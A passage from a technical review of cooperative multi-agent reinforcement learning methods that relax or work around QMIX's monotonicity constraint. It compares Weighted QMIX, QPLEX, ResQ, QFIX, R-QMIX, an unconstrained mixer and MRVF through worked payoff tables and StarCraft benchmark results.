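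In the game that gives a reward of 8 if both agents choose A and −p if only one does, the unweighted best fit at p = 16 makes both agents avoid A. With ideal central weighting and α = 0.1, the best fit instead ranks A first for both agents, with a weighted error of 51, against 83 for the next best order. When p exceeds about 91, the best fit at this α no longer leads both agents to A, so a larger penalty requires a smaller α.

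### A best action that training can abandon

Tao and colleagues give a game in which the best joint action is not a stable point of Weighted QMIX for any α. A smaller game shows how this result and the theorem can both hold, although they seem to contradict each other. In it, the agents currently choose (A, A), which gives a reward of 4. All joint actions are equally common, and α is 0.1.

| Agent 1, agent 2 | Payoff | Weight | Best fit if agent 1 ranks A first | Best fit if agent 1 ranks B first |
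|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | 4 | 1 | 4 | 3.91 |
| A, B | −4 | 0.1 | −1 | −4 |
| B, A | 3 | 0.1 | 3 | 3.91 |
| B, B | 2 | 0.1 | −1 | 2 |
| Weighted error | | | 1.8 | 0.09 |

The fit on the right has the lower error for every α. In that fit, (A, A) ties with (B, A) for the highest team value. But (B, B) has a higher team value than (A, B), so agent 1's individual value must be higher for B than for A. Agent 1 therefore switches to B, and the team receives 3 instead of 4. The theorem holds only in the weak sense that the best joint action is among those with the highest team value.

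The loss here is small, and the problem depends on how the agents explore. If they explore epsilon-greedily with ε below about 0.055, they choose (B, B) so rarely that ranking A first gives the lower error, and (A, A) is stable again.

Weighted QMIX also needs a second set of networks and a choice of α. Tao and colleagues found that it did worse than QMIX on some StarCraft maps. They say this happened because Q̂ barely distinguished between actions, independent exploration combined with the weights to reinforce local optima, and low weights wasted samples. Tests on one map with a different network for Q̂ and team-wide exploration supported their explanation.

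### QPLEX and ResQ

QPLEX can represent nearly any team value that satisfies IGM. Let V_i be agent i's highest individual value. Leaving out some transformations that do not affect this ability, QPLEX computes

Q_tot(τ, u) = Σ_i V_i + Σ_i λ_i(τ, u) · (Q_i(u_i) − V_i),

where every λ_i is positive. The differences in the second sum are zero for the greedy joint action and negative for any other choice. Because the weights depend on the whole joint action, the network can place each of the other joint actions at any level below the greedy one.

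This flexibility helps little if the agents start with the wrong greedy action. Tao and colleagues found games in which QPLEX has several suboptimal stable points, including one game that QMIX solves easily. The risky game with p = 12 shows how such a point arises. Suppose both agents currently rank B first, so the greedy payoff is 0. QPLEX then cannot give any joint action a higher team value than (B, B), although (A, A) has a payoff of 8. With uniform sampling, the best fit gives (A, A) and (B, B) a value of 4 each and matches the other seven payoffs exactly. The weights at (A, A) shrink to zero, so they pass no learning signal to the individual values of A.

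However, this analysis assumes that the error flows back through the weighted differences. Baisero and colleagues note that the QPLEX implementation blocks this path when it computes gradients, so the error reaches the individual values as it would in a plain sum. In the example, it would raise both agents' values for A and lower those for B, so learning would not stay stuck at the suboptimal point. It is therefore less certain that QPLEX, as people usually run it, has these suboptimal stable points.

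ResQ adds a correction to a monotonic value:

Q_tot(τ, u) = Q_mon(τ, u) + m(u) · Q_r(τ, u), with Q_r ≤ 0.

The mask m is 0 for the current greedy joint action and 1 for all others. Tao and colleagues prove that the best joint action is ResQ's only stable point, but that this point is always weakly stable, meaning that other greedy actions can achieve the same loss. In their counterexample, the best joint action has a payoff of 8. The next table starts from agents that already choose that action.

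| Agent 1, agent 2 | Payoff | Monotonic part | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 8 | 8 | 0 (masked) |
| 1, 2 | −12 | 8 | −20 |
| 1, 3 | −12 | 8 | −20 |
| 2, 1 | −12 | 8 | −20 |
| 2, 2 | 3 | 8 | −5 |
| 2, 3 | 0 | 9 | −9 |
| 3, 1 | −12 | 8 | −20 |
| 3, 2 | 0 | 8 | −8 |
| 3, 3 | 5 | 8 | −3 |

In every row the two parts add up to the payoff, so the loss is zero. (The original prints −4 in the last row, which would leave an error of 1.) But the agents act on the monotonic part, whose highest entry is now at (2, 3), where the payoff is 0. A monotonic part equal to 8 everywhere could also give zero loss and would let the agents stay at (1, 1), so the loss doesn't distinguish between the two solutions.

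Weak stability means that nothing brings the agents back to the optimum if noise or changing targets move them away. Training can still stay at the optimum, since the gradient is zero at any exact fit. Tao and colleagues attribute ResQ's large fluctuations in the hunt to this weak stability.

### Correcting an existing mixer

Baisero and colleagues argue that QPLEX is more complicated than it needs to be. Their method, QFIX, starts with a simpler mixer such as VDN or QMIX and computes how far each joint action falls below the greedy one:

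A(τ, u) = Q_old(τ, u) − max_u′ Q_old(τ, u′).

It then rescales this difference and adds a baseline:

Q_FIX(τ, u) = w(τ, u) · A(τ, u) + b(τ), with w > 0.

The greedy joint action has a difference of zero, so its value is b. Every other joint action has a negative difference, which stays negative when multiplied by a positive weight, so its value is below b. The greedy joint action therefore still has the highest value, as IGM requires.

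For example, QFIX can turn a plain sum into an exact fit of the risky game with p = 12. If each agent gives A the value 0 and B and C the value −1, the difference is 0 when both choose A, −1 when only one does and −2 when neither does. With b = 8 and weights of 20 and 4 for the last two cases, the team values in the three cases are 8, −12 and 0.

In practice, Baisero and colleagues use an additive version,

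Q_tot = Q_old + w · A + b, with w > −1,

which starts close to the old mixer when w and b are small. As in QPLEX, no gradient passes through A to the agents. They suggest that this keeps extreme weights from distorting the agents' learning signal, although they say that the reason it helps is not fully understood. In some runs they also penalised the size of the correction during roughly the first 5 per cent of training, so that the old mixer could learn first.

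Three versions of QFIX were tested on nine SMACv2 scenarios, with five runs each. QMIX often learned quickly but finished below the best methods, and correcting it with QFIX usually improved the final return. QPLEX did very well in four scenarios, did worse in three, and became unstable in two. All three versions of QFIX matched or slightly exceeded QPLEX overall, and their training was steadier. In three Overcooked kitchens, with 20 runs each, the version of QFIX built on QMIX did best.

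The gains over QPLEX do not come from larger networks, as the approximate number of mixer parameters for Protoss teams shows:

| Mixer | 5 against 5 | 20 against 20 |
|---|---|---|
| QMIX | 38,000 | 201,000 |
| QPLEX | 135,000 | 882,000 |
| QFIX built on VDN | 20,000 | 138,000 |
| QFIX built on QMIX | 54,000 | 743,000 |

QFIX built on VDN is smaller than QMIX itself. The version built on QMIX is more expensive, especially for large teams.

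The theory does not fully cover these StarCraft runs because the correction networks received the state but not the agents' histories. This common shortcut preserves IGM but cannot represent every value function consistent with it. Baisero and colleagues also stress that IGM guarantees neither an optimal policy nor convergence. An exact fit of the risky game requires both agents to rank A first, and training still has to produce that ranking.

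### Penalising negative slopes

*Relaxed Monotonic QMIX (R-QMIX)* (2026) removes the absolute value from QMIX's mixing weights, so an agent's slope g_i = ∂Q_tot/∂Q_i can become negative. It then adds a penalty to the loss:

L = L_TD + λ · mean of max(0, η − g_i)².

L_TD is the usual temporal-difference loss, and the mean covers all agents and valid steps in the batch. The margin η is 0.01, so the penalty applies to any slope below 0.01, including small positive ones. The penalty is much larger for strongly negative slopes than for slopes near zero. Before multiplication by λ, a slope of −1 adds 1.02 and a slope of zero adds 0.0001.

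Like the slope penalties discussed earlier, this penalty weakens if the network rescales the values. If an agent's individual values become 100 times larger and its slope shrinks from −1 to −0.01, the penalty falls from 1.02 to 0.0004, but the team values and the agents' choices can stay the same.

R-QMIX lacks the IGM guarantee. Each agent still chooses its own highest-valued action, but if some slopes are negative, another joint action may have a higher team value. The study tracked how often slopes fell below the margin, but not how often the agents' choices failed to maximise the team value.

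The reported gains are large on harder StarCraft maps. The table gives mean win rates over the last quarter of training, with six random seeds.

| Map | QMIX | QTRAN | R-QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Marines on each side | 97.4% | 99.0% | 98.2% |
| Mixed force (*MMM2*) | 42.3% | 24.7% | 97.1% |
| 6 Hydralisks against 8 Zealots | 0.0% | 1.4% | 57.5% |
| 27 Marines against 30 | 58.0% | 35.2% | 96.6% |

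Removing the constraint without adding the penalty (λ = 0) made training worse. The win rate with 27 Marines fell to 21.6 per cent, well below QMIX's 58.0 per cent. The ablation supports the penalty on that map but does not show that the agents needed negative slopes, because a version that kept slopes positive by other means might have done as well.

A second test is harder to interpret. It varied the margin on *MMM2* using one seed:

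| Margin η | Win rate in the last quarter |
|---|---|
| 0 | 92.4% |
| 0.01 | 12.4% |
| 0.02 | 93.3% |
| 0.03 | 89.2% |
| 0.04 | 0.0% |

There is no clear reason why a margin of 0.01 should fail when 0 and 0.02 both work. The seed is one of the six in the main experiment, where the same margin gave an average of 97.1 per cent with a standard deviation of only 1.3 points. Either the two experiments differed in some unreported setting, or repeated runs with the same seed can give very different results.

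Another drawback of R-QMIX is the tuning it needs. The penalty weight λ was different for each map, from an initial 0.3 with 27 Marines to a constant 1.6 with Hydralisks. On the easiest map, where R-QMIX learned faster than QMIX, the listed settings also give it a shorter exploration schedule than QMIX. The study did not compare R-QMIX with Weighted QMIX or QPLEX.

### Removing the constraint entirely

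In *Beyond Monotonicity*, Hu, Cui and colleagues (2025) let the mixing network learn any function of the individual values. They argue that training can reach a solution that satisfies IGM without the monotonicity constraint if the agents mostly act greedily.

Their theory covers a game with a single state. Let q contain all the individual values and μ(u; q) be the probability of joint action u when each agent draws its actions from a softmax over its values. The loss is

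L(q) = Σ_u μ(u; q) · (payoff(u) − Q_tot(u; q))².

An unrestricted mixer can make this loss zero even if the agents' greedy actions are wrong, because it can learn to reverse an agent's ranking of its actions. Hu and colleagues claim that these bad solutions are saddle points, where the loss falls in at least one direction, so a small disturbance would let training escape. Solutions whose greedy joint action is the best one would be stable.

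The proof for the bad solutions cannot be right. The loss is a weighted sum of squares, so it is never negative, and any point where it equals zero is a minimum. The proof also assumes that changing one agent's greedy action can always raise the payoff. That is false in one of the paper's games, where both agents receive 0 for (B, B) and −12 if only one of them switches to A, so they can raise the payoff only by switching together.

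The algorithm's updates also differ from the theoretical gradient, which includes a term for how changes in q affect the agents' choice of actions. The updates contain no such term because the algorithm samples past episodes from a replay buffer and treats them as fixed data.

The next table gives the payoff of the greedy joint action in two one-step games. The unconstrained method uses epsilon-greedy exploration. In Game A, the payoff is 12 if both agents choose A, −12 if only one does, and 0 otherwise. In Game B, the payoff is 12 for (A, A), 10 if either agent chooses C, and 0 otherwise.

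| Method | Game A | Game B | Learned payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| QMIX | 0 | 10 | Wrong for many joint actions |
| QPLEX | 12 | 12 | Accurate mainly for the greedy joint action |
| QTRAN | 12 | 12 | Accurate |
| Unconstrained mixer | 12 | 12 | Accurate |

Hu and colleagues count QPLEX as a failure because it does not reproduce the payoffs, but its agents choose the best joint action in both games. These games therefore show an advantage over QMIX, but not over every method that keeps IGM.

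For longer tasks, the method makes two other changes. Without monotonicity, the agents' greedy actions may not give the maximum needed for the training target, so Hu and colleagues use the next joint action that the agents actually took:

y = r + γ Q_tot(τ′, u′_taken, s′).

The method uses the target of SARSA, an older form of temporal-difference learning, and averages such targets over different numbers of steps. The stored actions include exploratory ones and come from older policies, and the method does not correct for this.

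The other change is random network distillation, an exploration bonus. One network with fixed random weights turns each state into a set of numbers, and a second network learns to predict those numbers. The prediction error is large in unfamiliar states, so adding it to the reward encourages the agents to visit new ones.

With both changes, the method beat QMIX, QPLEX and QTRAN on three StarCraft maps and three football tasks, with five runs each. On *MMM2* it learned slightly more slowly than QMIX and ended at about the same level. It was also slower with five Marines against six, but eventually caught up.

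Removing the constraint from QMIX without other changes gave very poor results on a hard StarCraft map, as it did in the R-QMIX ablation. Hu and colleagues conclude that the constraint is useful in most cases. Adding the SARSA-style target or the exploration bonus to ordinary QMIX did not consistently help, so the gains depend on the combination. The combination loses the IGM guarantee and adds two more networks and a bonus weight to tune.

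### Choosing in several rounds

Tao and colleagues keep a monotonic mixer but use it more than once at each step. Their multi-round value factorisation, or MRVF, also learns an unrestricted team value Q̂. In the first round, the monotonic value fits Q̂ as usual and the agents find a greedy joint action u¹. In each later round k, the target is the improvement over the previous choice, with negative amounts set to zero:

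max(Q̂(u) − Q̂(u^(k−1)), 0).

The game used above for ResQ shows the effect. Under uniform sampling, the best monotonic fit has its maximum at (3, 3), which gives a reward of 5. Its mean squared error is 36.2, compared with 45.6 for the best monotonic fit with its maximum at (1, 1).

| Joint action | First-round target | Second-round target | Third-round target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
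| 2, 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| The two that pay 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The four that pay −12 | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| Greedy choice | (3, 3) | (1, 1) | Any |

Clipping removes the rival payoffs and the penalties around the best joint action. The second-round target is therefore monotonic, and the mixer can fit it exactly. In the third round, no joint action offers a further improvement, so the choice is arbitrary. The agents therefore stop as soon as Q̂ shows no improvement and keep the previous joint action.

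The guarantee that each round improves on the last follows from the earlier result that the ideal QMIX cannot settle on a lowest-valued joint action. The guarantee depends on the same assumptions as that result, and also requires an exact Q̂ and enough rounds, although the experiments used only three.

Tao and colleagues tested MRVF on the random one-step games mentioned earlier, which they call "risk-reward" games. Each agent has a list of non-negative rewards for its actions. If all the agents choose matching actions, the team receives the sum of their rewards, and otherwise it loses that sum. An action with a higher reward therefore also adds a larger loss when a teammate fails to match it. With three agents and five actions, two teammates choosing at random will both match the third agent's action only one time in 25. This helps explain why QMIX usually ends at the smallest positive payoff,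 since the actions that produce it risk the smallest loss.

| Agents and actions each | Joint actions with a positive payoff | Other methods | MRVF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 5 | 5 of 125 | QMIX finds the smallest, QTRAN and Weighted QMIX a moderate one | Always finds the best |
| 5 and 5 | 5 of 3,125 | Rarely find any | Usually finds the best |
| 5 and 8 | 8 of 32,768 | Do worse than MRVF | Struggles to find the best |

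In ablations on the five random games of each size and on the hunt, a version that used the original payoffs as the target in every round did worse, so extra rounds alone do not explain the results. As the punishment in the hunt increased from 0 to 5, the share of final actions that came from the second round rose from 30 per cent to nearly 50 per cent. Only about 5 per cent of final actions came from the third round in the hunt and StarCraft.

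The main drawback is that the agents can no longer act separately. After the first round, each agent needs all its teammates' choices from the previous round. Deciding when to stop requires Q̂, which uses all the agents' histories and, on most of the StarCraft maps, the global state. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that their method can be seen as several rounds of communication. Its computation grows with K(N + 1) for K rounds and N agents, compared with N for QMIX, and learning can be slower because the mixer depends on Q̂ becoming accurate first.

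### Why a tuned QMIX can keep up in StarCraft

These results seem to conflict with an earlier study. In *Rethinking the Implementation Tricks and Monotonicity Constraint in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Jian Hu and colleagues found that a well-tuned QMIX matched or beat less constrained variants on StarCraft tasks. They attributed much of the variants' reported advantage to differences in implementation.

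The StarCraft reward helps explain this. One unit's action at one step usually affects only the damage it deals, so small coordination mistakes have little effect on the reward. On a map with three Stalkers against five Zealots, Tao and colleagues calculate a maximum return of 1,000 before scaling, of which 750 comes from damage, 50 from kills and 200 from winning.

In their example, two units choose among three enemies. The payoffs are not monotonic, because a unit's best target depends on its partner's. If the partner chooses at random, attacking enemy A, which is already weakened, averages 0.875, attacking B or C averages 0.775, and holding fire averages −1.225. Attacking A is also part of the best joint action, whose payoff is 2.2. A method that ranks actions by their average payoffs will find this action, even though it cannot reproduce the whole payoff table.

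The constraint therefore does little harm in many StarCraft battles. It also ensures, from the first update, that the greedy joint action is the one with the highest team value, so every training target uses the right maximum. *Beyond Monotonicity* and *Relaxed Monotonic QMIX (R-QMIX)* both report poor results after removing the constraint, which is consistent with this benefit.

The comparisons from 2025 and 2026 do not settle how much of an advantage looser methods still have. MRVF was within five percentage points of the best result on six StarCraft maps, and QMIX on three. Tao and colleagues attribute the slight gain from extra rounds on these maps to the additional information agents receive, not to better handling of non-monotonic payoffs. In SMACv2, MRVF and QMIX had similar win rates.

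Some of the larger gains over QMIX depend on how well QMIX performed in each study. On *MMM2*, R-QMIX beat QMIX by 55 percentage points, but Hu and colleagues found almost no difference between QMIX and their unconstrained method. With six Hydralisks against eight Zealots, QMIX made no progress in the R-QMIX study, but Tao and colleagues found only a slight difference between QMIX and MRVF. The studies used different training settings, so the size of the gap on one map is weak evidence about the effect of the constraint alone.

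Tasks that punish failed coordination are a better test of whether a looser constraint prevents passivity. In one such task, the hunt, MRVF kept capturing prey at a punishment of −5. The published tests of QFIX, R-QMIX and the unconstrained mixer do not include the hunt.
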